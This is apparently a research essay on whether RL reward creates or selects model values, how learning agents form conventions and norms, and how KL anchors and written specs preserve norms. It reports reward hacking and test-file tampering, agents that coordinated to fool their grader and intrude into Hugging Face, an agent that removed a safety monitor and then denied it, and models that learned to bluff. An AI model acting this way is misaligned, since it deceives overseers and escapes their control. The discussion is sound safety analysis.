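*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, reward selects among values that came from people. The paper leaves open whether a model can also have goals that don't belong to the character. A reader's comment on the paper describes a third possibility, taken from the scenario *AI 2027*, in which greatly expanded RL gradually distorts the existing character instead of replacing it with another.

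The argument resembles the dispute over whether RL creates skills or selects them, and some of the same tests would help:

| Experiment | Expected if values come from reward | Expected if reward selects an inherited character |
|---|---|---|
| Give different pretrained models the same long RL run | Their conduct becomes alike, even in matters where they began far apart | Their original differences persist |
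| Reward one narrow kind of cheating | Mainly the rewarded conduct changes | Other traits that go with cheating in human text appear too |
| Sample the pretrained model thousands of times | It almost never acts as the RL-trained model does | It sometimes acts that way |

Results from Christian and colleagues' reward models are mixed on the first test. The gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed with training, but the gap with Qwen did not close. These reward models learned from people's preferences, however, and the test would be more informative with RLVR.

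On the second test, existing evidence favours selection. Højmark and colleagues cite experiments in which training on open reward hacking also increased misconduct on unrelated prompts, as we would expect if the model had taken on the character of a cheat. They suggest instead that the model learns to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task well.

The o3 result fits either account. Human writing includes many students who care only about marks and employees who care only about targets, so a reward-seeking model might be imitating them. The evidence that its values come from reward would be stronger if RL produced aims that the pretrained model almost never expressed, and if the model pursued them in situations unlike any where it had earned reward.

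Changing whether a model is being scored could show whether it acts for reward or from a settled character. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which studies models trained to have a particular character and then rewarded for misbehaving, includes prompts that could test this. In one, "John" says that he grades the model's answers, marks down caution and wants the conversation kept secret. Other versions give him a different name, reword the message, or add that he is off duty and the conversation isn't being scored. A model that acts for reward should behave differently when it isn't being scored, but not when only the name changes. If it misbehaves just as readily when John is off duty, it may have acquired a lasting disposition or a habit triggered by the opening words, and the reworded message would help to tell which.

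## Do populations of learning agents form norms of their own?

When many agents learn alongside each other, the reward for an action depends partly on what the others do. Reward can then lead them all to behave alike without anyone having chosen the behaviour. The simplest result is a convention, a shared way of acting that works because others do the same, though a different one would have worked as well.

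### Which side of the corridor?

Imagine delivery robots that meet in pairs in a narrow hospital corridor. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass and each earns 1. Otherwise they block each other and earn nothing. When a share x of the robots keeps left, keeping left earns x on average and keeping right earns 1 − x, so a robot that learns from reward drifts towards whatever most of the others do. If all the robots keep left with the same probability p, then in a simple model of reward learning the average change in p is proportional to

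p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This is zero at p = 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. If a few chance encounters push p up to 0.52, the robots will probably all end up keeping left. If they push it down to 0.48, the robots will probably all end up keeping right. The rewards favour neither side, so the side they settle on depends on chance.

A group can also settle on the worse convention by chance. Suppose that keeping right earns each robot 2, because the doors are on the other side. A robot still earns more by keeping left if over two thirds of the robots it meets do the same. If ten robots start by choosing at random, eight or more keep left in about one group in 18, and reward then pushes that group towards keeping left, even though this earns everyone less. Once the group has settled, a robot that tries keeping right alone gets blocked.

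Zschache (2017) simulated coordination games with a learning rule based on evidence about how people respond to reward. The simulated actors established conventions, and their success depended on the payoffs and on who interacted with whom.

### A crop that nobody prefers

Agents can settle on a convention even when they have different preferences. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) studied agents that learn habits from reward, without planning ahead or reasoning about one another. The agents established conventions, switched between them, and worked against their own preferred outcome when coordination required it.

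*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) adapts the game from that study. Sixteen agents share a field of red, green and blue berries and can replant any patch in another colour. The larger a colour's share of the field, the faster its berries grow. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, half get twice as much from green, and none prefer blue.

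If growth is proportional to a colour's share, and one ordinary berry is worth 1, the harvest from a full field compares as follows:

| What the field contains | Worth to agents who prefer red | Worth to agents who prefer green |
|---|---|---|
| Only red | 2 | 1 |
| Only green | 1 | 2 |
| Only blue | 1 | 1 |
| An even mixture | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Any single colour, even blue, is better for everyone than a mixture. But each group prefers a different colour, and every agent would rather eat while others plant.

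The agents can punish one another with a beam that freezes its target for 25 time steps. A second hit soon afterwards takes away 10 points and removes the target for a while. An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and tends to turn grey after eating, so others can see who has been planting what and who has probably been idle.

Vinitsky and colleagues gave each agent a classifier, a network that learned what the group disapproved of from every punishment and every chance to punish that an agent passed up. An agent earned a small extra reward for punishing when its classifier predicted that the group would, and lost twice as much for punishing when its classifier predicted that the group would not. The researchers did not specify which behaviour deserved punishment.

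This arrangement amplifies chance differences. If agents hit green planters slightly more often early on, the classifiers learn the pattern, the extra reward encourages more agents to follow it, and planting green brings larger losses. Over 20 runs, the most common colour came to fill more than half the field on average, and the agents earned more in total than agents without classifiers, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. The total number of hits did not noticeably change, so the gain must have come from a change in whom the agents punished.

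Some groups of agents settled on planting blue. Every agent would have done at least as well with red or green, and half would have done better, but any agent that planted another colour risked punishment. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to the arbitrariness of human norms, and warn that in some games their agents might adopt only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

In a second game, agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. Classifiers trained only on punishments the agent had seen helped less than classifiers trained on all punishments. When the researchers let the classifiers keep learning throughout training, instead of freezing them early, the gains appeared and then faded. One possible reason is that once all the agents obey a norm, the classifier gets no new examples of violations and loses the ability to recognize them.

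### A pointless taboo that helped

In Fiji, fear of other people's anger gave pregnant women an immediate reason to avoid toxic fish. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) built a game in which punishment can do the same for agents that learn from reward (*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*).

Eight agents at a time, from a population of 12, gather berries of 24 colours for 1,000 time steps. Each berry is worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats it, every berry is worth 1 point to that agent. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it can hardly tell which one lowered its rewards. The agents also discount later rewards by 1% per step, so a loss 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value.

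In some populations, eating the poisonous berry is taboo. An agent that breaks the taboo is marked by a change of colour that only the other agents can see. An agent that uses a punishing beam loses 20 points, and the agent it hits loses 35. Hitting a marked agent earns the user 35 points, for a net gain of 15, but the group still loses 20.

The researchers compared populations with no taboo, populations with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and populations with that taboo and another on a harmless berry. They call the extra taboo a "silly rule".

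The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo. After the early stages of training, agents with a taboo also earned more in total than those without, even counting the points lost to punishment. Adding the silly rule raised earnings further in the middle of training. This advantage was statistically significant in the fourth, fifth and sixth tenths of the run, and two of these three results remained significant after correction for ten comparisons. By the end, populations with and without the silly rule earned about the same.

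Köster and colleagues explain the benefit by the order in which agents learn. Agents first have to learn to recognise a marked agent, chase it and hit it. They can learn which berries lead to punishment only once punishment is quick and reliable. A second taboo produces more violations early in training, which gives agents more practice at punishing, and they can use this skill to enforce any taboo. Among 15 populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more early on spent less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79). When the silly rule was added, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and could have been due to chance.

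*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, also reports that some populations with only the useful taboo relapsed into punishing innocent agents, while populations that also had the silly rule did not. The silly rule tended to help more when there were more colours of berry or the poison took longer to work, though the pattern was uneven.

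The game's rules set which berries were taboo and guaranteed a net reward for punishing offenders, so the agents did not invent either taboo. None of them discovered the poison either. The experiment therefore shows how reward learners can maintain an opaque norm once they have it. They maintain a useless norm just as readily, because breaking either taboo brings the same punishment and they cannot tell which one protects them.

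### Language models that agree on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported a coordination experiment with language models in Science Advances in 2025. They formed populations of 24 to 200 agents. In each round, two randomly selected agents each chose a name from a shared list. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if not, and each then saw the other's choice. An agent's prompt described only its own recent encounters and did not mention a wider group, yet whole populations came to use a single name.

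These agents adapted within a conversation. The points were text in a prompt, and no reward changed the models' weights. If someone clears the prompts, the convention disappears unless somebody has kept the record or trained a later model on it. Training would make the convention part of the later model's inherited prior.

Some names won more often than chance would predict, even where agents with no history showed no preference among them. This can happen if agents respond differently to a mismatch depending on which name they used. Suppose every new agent picks X or Y with equal probability. After a mismatch, the agent that said Y switches to X 60% of the time, but the agent that said X switches to Y only 50% of the time. Each mismatch then adds 0.1 X users on average, so a large group will almost always settle on X. A developer who tested the agents one at a time, with no history in their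 prompts, would find no bias.

Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a name other than the established one. A large enough minority of these agents could overturn the convention, and the size needed varied widely between models.

Memory is one thing that could affect the size. Suppose that a share c of a large population always uses the new name, and that everyone else uses whichever name most of their last three partners used. If x is the share now using the new name, the share in the next round is

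c + (1 − c)(3x² − 2x³),

where 3x² − 2x³ is the probability that at least two of three partners use it. If c is below one ninth, x stops rising while most agents still use the old name. If c is above one ninth, x climbs until everybody has switched.

| Partners each agent remembers | Committed minority needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any size |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| Very many | Nearly 50% |

Agents with short memories are easy to convert because a few chance meetings can look like a majority. Real language models do not follow such a simple rule, but the example shows why no single percentage should apply to all of them.

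### Alignment by socialization

Agents can also start learning from one another without anyone planning it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI put about 1,200 agents in separate computing environments and gave each a cybersecurity task. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) recounts how the agents found a package registry that all of them could reach, turned it into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded the agents. They also found agents that refused, held back, or helped others with no benefit to themselves. Nobody has established how the agents acquired these habits.

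Brennan and colleagues propose shaping agents through experience in environments where people supply the rewards. In their model, copies of an agent choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each round, the environment rewards one of these choices, the same one for every copy. Copies that chose it multiply, and the others disappear.

Suppose that people reward the task in 80% of rounds and the rule in 20%. If every copy always chooses the task, the whole population dies out the first time people reward the rule. If a share f chooses the task, the population's average growth rate is, apart from a constant,

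0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f),

which is highest at f = 0.8. The fastest-growing population therefore makes each choice as often as people reward it. An individual copy would do better by always choosing the task, since it would succeed 80% of the time instead of 68%.

An agent can learn these proportions by counting how often people have rewarded each choice in each kind of situation. Brennan and colleagues call this socialization. They then ask what happens if the agent moves to a test environment that rewards only completed tasks. The table covers situations where people never reward breaking the rule, under the assumption that an evaluator checks one decision each time such a situation arises.

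| Experiences with people | Task-only experiences before most copies break the rule | Before a first violation is likelier than not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

With a hundred times as much experience with people, an agent's general tendency is a hundred times harder to reverse, but its first violation takes only about nine times as long to occur. The tendency is far less stable in an agent that forgets. If each new experience moves it a tenth of the way towards the latest reward, seven task-only experiences reverse it, however long the agent spent with people.

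Small neural networks behaved similarly. A network learned to predict which choice people would reward and kept training on its whole history. After about 21 task-only experiences per situation, it broke the rule 12% of the time. Similar networks that trained only on the newest experience broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four such experiences.

Later training could plausibly weaken earlier conduct, and continued exposure to the old experience could plausibly protect it. This is easy to test, and Brennan and colleagues propose a test on a language model but have not run it. Other parts of the theory are less convincing as an account of how agents learn. Matching people's proportions is best only because one shared event eliminates every copy that chose wrongly. If each copy were judged independently, always choosing the task would be best. The networks that learned by repeating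 their own rewarded actions, which is closer to RLVR, did not match the proportions. They moved towards always making whichever choice people rewarded more often.

The model also assumes that agents cannot influence how their behaviour is judged, although agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to do so. Its copies never observe or punish one another, so "socialization" here means learning from people's rewards and does not cover what agents might teach each other on a message board. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that a badly designed environment would socialize agents towards bad conduct just as effectively.

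### Is a convention a value?

The corridor robots keep left because they are rewarded for passing each other, and would change sides as soon as the others did. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* distinguishes following a norm as a means to something else from following it as an end, and suggests measuring the difference by how much compliance depends on outside reward. By that standard, the robots have a convention but no value attached to it, since they keep left only for the reward.

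The berry gatherers are a harder case. At various points in training, Köster and colleagues switched off learning and put individual agents alone in an empty room with a single berry. Agents from populations with the silly rule avoided the harmless taboo berry, although nobody was there to punish them. People likewise copy needless steps when they are alone. The study did not test what would happen if the agents kept learning in the empty room, but they would probably have eventually tried the berry, gained 4 points and lost the habit. The time this took would roughly measure how far the taboo had become something like a value.

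Conformity alone is weak evidence of a norm. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* describes female fruit flies that watch other females mate and then prefer males of the same colour, which creates local traditions, and asks whether this is enough to call flies normative creatures. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents come closer to having norms because they punish those who deviate, but they do so because their designers rewarded them for siding with the group. This reward is a crude version of the social drive that Byrnes found missing from Silver and Sutton's proposal, and it would make an agent side with whatever group surrounded it, human or machine.

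Each agent in such a group still learns by trial and error from its own rewards, but this has become social learning again, because other agents' behaviour determines much of what earns those rewards. The result is a small culture that may preserve useful discoveries, pointless taboos and a crop that no agent likes. Nothing in the process makes this culture resemble human culture, unless people's behaviour and reactions also affect the agents' rewards.

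### When the agents meet people

A convention that machines learn among themselves can fail when they work with people. Robots that trained together and settled on keeping left would do badly in a hospital where the nurses keep right. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* argues that in traffic, language and teamwork, agents that learn together in simulation are likely to find a policy that earns high rewards in training but fails to coordinate with the group they later join. Its remedy is to add observations of that group to self-play. For similar reasons, researchers have kept agents for the board game Diplomacy close to human play.

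People could also correct the agents as they go. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that human drivers and self-driving cars could honk at one another, and that a shared record of the honks would let self-driving cars adapt to the driving habits of each city. This would work best where people do most of the honking, because if self-driving cars greatly outnumbered human drivers, the record would mainly show what other self-driving cars honk at.

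Which convention agents adopt also depends on how often they meet people. If 15% of their encounters were with people who refused to change, agents that followed the majority of their last three partners would eventually adopt the human convention, while agents that remembered many more partners would keep their own. In practice, people might change first, because a nurse who keeps meeting robots on the left will soon start keeping left herself.

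## Can a reward-trained system keep norms that its reward does not measure?

A nurse who keeps getting in a robot's way can teach it which side of the corridor to use. Most people affected by an AI system have no such influence on its training, so the norms that protect them have to be preserved in some other way. Developers can keep the system close to the behaviour it inherited from people, or they can write norms down and train the system on them.

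### A price on leaving the prior

The usual way to keep a model close to its inherited behaviour is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If a model gave an answer y with probability π₀(y) before RL and gives it with probability π(y) now, the divergence is

D = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero if nothing has changed, and large if the model often gives answers that it used to give rarely. Training then looks for the policy with the highest value of

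expected reward − βD,

where β is the price of moving away. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where r(y) is the answer's reward.

Suppose a coding model leaves the test files alone 90% of the time before RL, and altering them earns 1 extra unit of reward. The odds of altering them start at 1 to 9. Training multiplies the first number by exp(1/β). If β is 1, the odds become 2.7 to 9, so the model alters the tests 23% of the time. If β is 0.2, the odds become 148 to 9, and it alters them 94% of the time. The table shows how often the model ends up altering the tests if it starts with a weaker or stronger habit of leaving them alone.

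| Before RL, leaves the tests alone | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 23% | 45% | 94% |
| 99% of the time | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 99.9% of the time | 0.3% | 0.7% | 13% |

If altering the tests earned no extra reward, the model would leave them alone as often as before, whatever the value of β. A norm that the reward does not measure is therefore fairly safe as long as breaking it earns nothing extra. When breaking it does earn more, the model keeps the norm only if the gain is small compared with β or the habit was very strong to begin with.

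Raising β protects the norm but also slows learning. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to calculate how much RLVR raises a model's accuracy. With β at 0.2, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time before training solves it 94% of the time afterward. A β low enough for the model to learn the mathematics also lets it learn to alter the tests.

The protection also weakens if developers replace the anchor with the newly trained model after each run. If they train with β at 1, each run multiplies the odds that the model alters the tests by 2.7. No single run would look alarming, but after five the model alters the tests 94% of the time, the same as after one run with β at 0.2.

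These figures describe where training ends up if it runs long enough and the network can represent the best policy. A short run would stop before reaching that point.

### Diplomacy with people

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They reveal their moves at the same time, and a unit can support another player's unit. Only one player can win outright, but hardly anyone wins without help. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studies a version in which players cannot talk, so they must judge one another's intentions from their moves. Human players have habits that make this easier, but a program that plays only against itself gets no reward for learning them.

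An earlier program called DORA learned Diplomacy by self-play, starting from random networks. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) reports that DORA reached superhuman strength in a two-player version. In the seven-player game, one program trained on human games lost heavily against six copies of DORA, but one copy of DORA did no better than average against programs trained on human games.

Bakhtin and colleagues kept self-play but added a penalty for departing from human play. Their two Diplodocus agents maximise expected score minus λD, where D is the divergence from a network trained to imitate human games and λ, like β, sets the weight of the penalty. During training, each simulated player was randomly given a λ of either 0.0001 or 0.1 for Diplodocus-Low, and either 0.01 or 0.1 for Diplodocus-High. The agents therefore practised with players that kept to human habits to different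 degrees. AlphaStar had used a similar penalty, but mainly to help it explore.

The researchers tested the agents against a mixture of other programs and then against people. In the human tournament, 62 people played 200 games. Each game had six people and one program, and the people did not know which player was the program. A player's score is the square of its number of supply centres divided by the sum of all seven players' squares, so the average score is 14.3%.

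| Agent | How it learned | Score among programs | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Self-play from random networks | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | Self-play after imitating people | 15% | Not tested |
| BRBot | Practice against imitations of people | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with an anchor | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with an anchor | 28% | 27% |

DNVI is the closest parallel to a language model that is trained first to imitate people and then on reward, with no penalty for departing from human behaviour. It scored only two points more than DORA, and its moves became less human as training went on. Diplodocus-High improved its score while still predicting human moves well. So in this game, starting from human behaviour helped little unless something kept the agent close to that behaviour.

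In games with people, both versions of Diplodocus scored about twice as much as DORA, but the standard errors of three to four points were too large to show that Diplodocus was better than BRBot or the best human players. Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent was which, and each named a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

However, after the first turn, both Diplodocus agents chose their own moves with λ at 0.0001, which left them almost free to play whatever scored best. The stronger anchor mainly shaped what they expected other players to do. The agents' success shows that knowing human conventions helps when playing with humans, which Byrnes's agent could also have learned by watching the ice-cream queue. It is weaker evidence that an anchored agent would keep a convention when doing so lowered its score.

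### What reinforcement learning leaves alone

RL may stay fairly close to the prior even without a penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. The reward depended only on success or failure. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

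As the RL models improved at the new task, their scores on earlier tasks hardly changed. The supervised models did about as well on the new task but lost much of their earlier ability, especially after training on mathematics.

Suppose a model writes a correct booking function with a loop 30% of the time and with a comprehension 10% of the time, and fails the other 60%. RL works on the model's own answers, so it can raise both correct versions in proportion, to 75% and 25%. Fine-tuning the model instead on examples that all use comprehensions makes it use them 100% of the time. Both resulting models always succeed, but the RL model has a divergence of 0.92 from the original and the fine-tuned model 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the successful policy closest to the starting point.

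Actual runs are less tidy. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, RL left a model with far fewer ways of opening an answer.

The divergence on the new task also predicted how much a model would forget. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even, and 71% in the language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes only the 96% figure.

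Another group had suggested that RL forgets less because it also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by training a model only on its own correct answers, which preserved old abilities about as well as ordinary RL. A method that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as supervised training. The amount of forgetting depended on whether the model learned from its own answers. In the digit experiment, supervised training caused even less forgetting than RL when the researchers chose the labels that required the least change to the model.

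*Retaining by Doing* (2025) qualifies the result with a simple simulation, in which supervised training could cause less forgetting than RL if the original policy favoured a single kind of answer. RL caused less forgetting when the policy favoured several kinds, which is probably the more realistic case for language models.

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the pattern holds in the largest models, and their tests mostly measured knowledge and skill. The result is encouraging for norms that don't conflict with the reward, because a model can learn to write better code without changing how it speaks to users. But closeness to the prior only determines which policy a model learns among those that earn the same reward. If every answer that passes the tests also breaks a norm, even the successful policy closest to the prior breaks it every time. Bottman and Oblomkov's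 models also trained on their own answers, and some still learned to bluff when honesty earned too little reward.

### Staying in character

A norm can also lose ground when the grader has no opinion about it. Oh and colleagues studied personas, which are roles such as "kindergartener" that a prompt asks a model to play. They describe RLVR as a filter on styles of answering. If a style leads to the right answer with probability μ, RLVR multiplies its share of the answers by a number proportional to

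1 + (exp(1/β) − 1)μ.

A model might answer like a child half the time and like an expert the other half, and be right 20% of the time in the childlike style and 80% in the expert style. With β at 0.2, training would reduce the childlike style from 50% of its answers to 20%, even though no grader penalized the style itself. Cautious or courteous answers could become rarer in the same way if they failed slightly more often.

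The researchers trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics and then tested how consistently each stayed in an assigned role. The original scored 3.19, the copy trained with RLVR 3.06 and the copy with supervised training 2.53. RLVR lowered the score about a fifth as much as supervised training did, which fits the findings of *RL's Razor*.

PerMix-RLVR, the proposed remedy, includes a randomly chosen persona in every training prompt but still rewards the model only for right answers. This raised the score to 3.41, above the original. Practising in many roles seems to have been enough to keep the model in role without a reward for doing so, which suggests that varied training situations can protect some behaviour that the reward does not measure.

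Marks and colleagues propose that the assistant is itself a character. If so, RLVR might weaken a model's adherence to that character too. But a model that is less easily swayed by roles might also be harder to persuade to play a villain. The experiment tested neither possibility.

### Writing the norms down

Developers can also state the norms they want and train models on that statement. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant social and professional norms.

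A developer can use such a document to score a model's answers. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a test in which a second model grades answers for compliance with the Spec, using a short rubric for each prompt. If a developer used scores like these as a reward, a written norm would affect training to the extent that the grader detected violations.

Suppose again that altering the tests earns 1 extra unit and β is 0.2, but the grader now deducts 4 units whenever it detects a violation. If it has a 50% chance of detecting each violation, altering the tests loses 1 unit on average, and the model ends up doing so less than 0.1% of the time. If it always detects half of the kinds of violation and never detects the other half, the model still commits the undetected kinds 94% of the time. Predictable gaps in detection do the most harm here, as they did in the version of Rogers' model with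 an imperfect check.

The other way is to teach a model the reasons for a norm, which could strengthen the habit of following it before training starts to reward breaking it. In the earlier table, a model that altered the tests 0.1% of the time at the start ended up altering them 13% of the time, while one that started at 10% ended up at 94%. Reasons might also help where nobody has written a rule. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover.

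OpenAI has been exploring new training methods for this purpose but has not yet shared results. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before it updated the Spec, OpenAI said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

OpenAI's updated Model Spec covers some conduct that may not be scored. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a rule that the model should treat its side effects as real unless told otherwise, even if the task looks like a training run or an evaluation. He thinks the rule should cover all effects. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. A model could get such examples right for the wrong reason, and this would show only when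 two values conflict.

Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. He regrets that OpenAI treated its guidance on loving humanity and being curious as a matter of style, and removed or reduced it. No published experiment has shown which kind of document better protects norms that the reward leaves out.

Neither kind can include a norm that its writers don't know about, and giving reasons doesn't help with opaque norms, which no one can yet explain. For example, cooking maize with lime helps prevent pellagra, but before anyone could explain why, a model that had learned to follow norms only for good reasons might have left out the lime.

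### Bad customs and rare discoveries

A penalty that anchors a model to its prior preserves whatever the prior contains. Suppose a medical model has inherited a habit of taking men's reports of pain more seriously than women's. If the reward doesn't measure the difference, the penalty preserves this habit just as it preserves honesty. Someone who notices the bias can write a rule against it or reward fairer treatment, but the penalty also makes that correction harder.

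The penalty holds back discoveries even more strongly, because they start out rare. If the model tries a new proof technique once in a million attempts, and the technique also earns 1 extra unit of reward, then with β at 1 the model would use it only about three times in a million. Developers would have to lower β to about 0.07 for the model to use it half the time, and by then the model would alter the tests more than 99.99% of the time. They can protect the norm and get the discovery only if the discovery earns much more reward. If it earned 10 units, the model would use it almost every time with β at 0.5, while the rate of altering the tests would rise to 45%.

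Without an anchor to human play, DORA settled on a way of playing seven-player Diplomacy that differed radically from that of programs trained on human games and worked very well among its own copies. This is a drawback for someone who wants a partner in a game with people, but a researcher who wants to know what other ways of playing exist may prefer it.

Developers could set β low where software checks a proof and high where an answer affects people. But someone would first have to sort the inherited habits into techniques the system may improve and norms it should keep. The two-day wait before a Tukanoan cook bakes her manioc, for example, looks like a technique.
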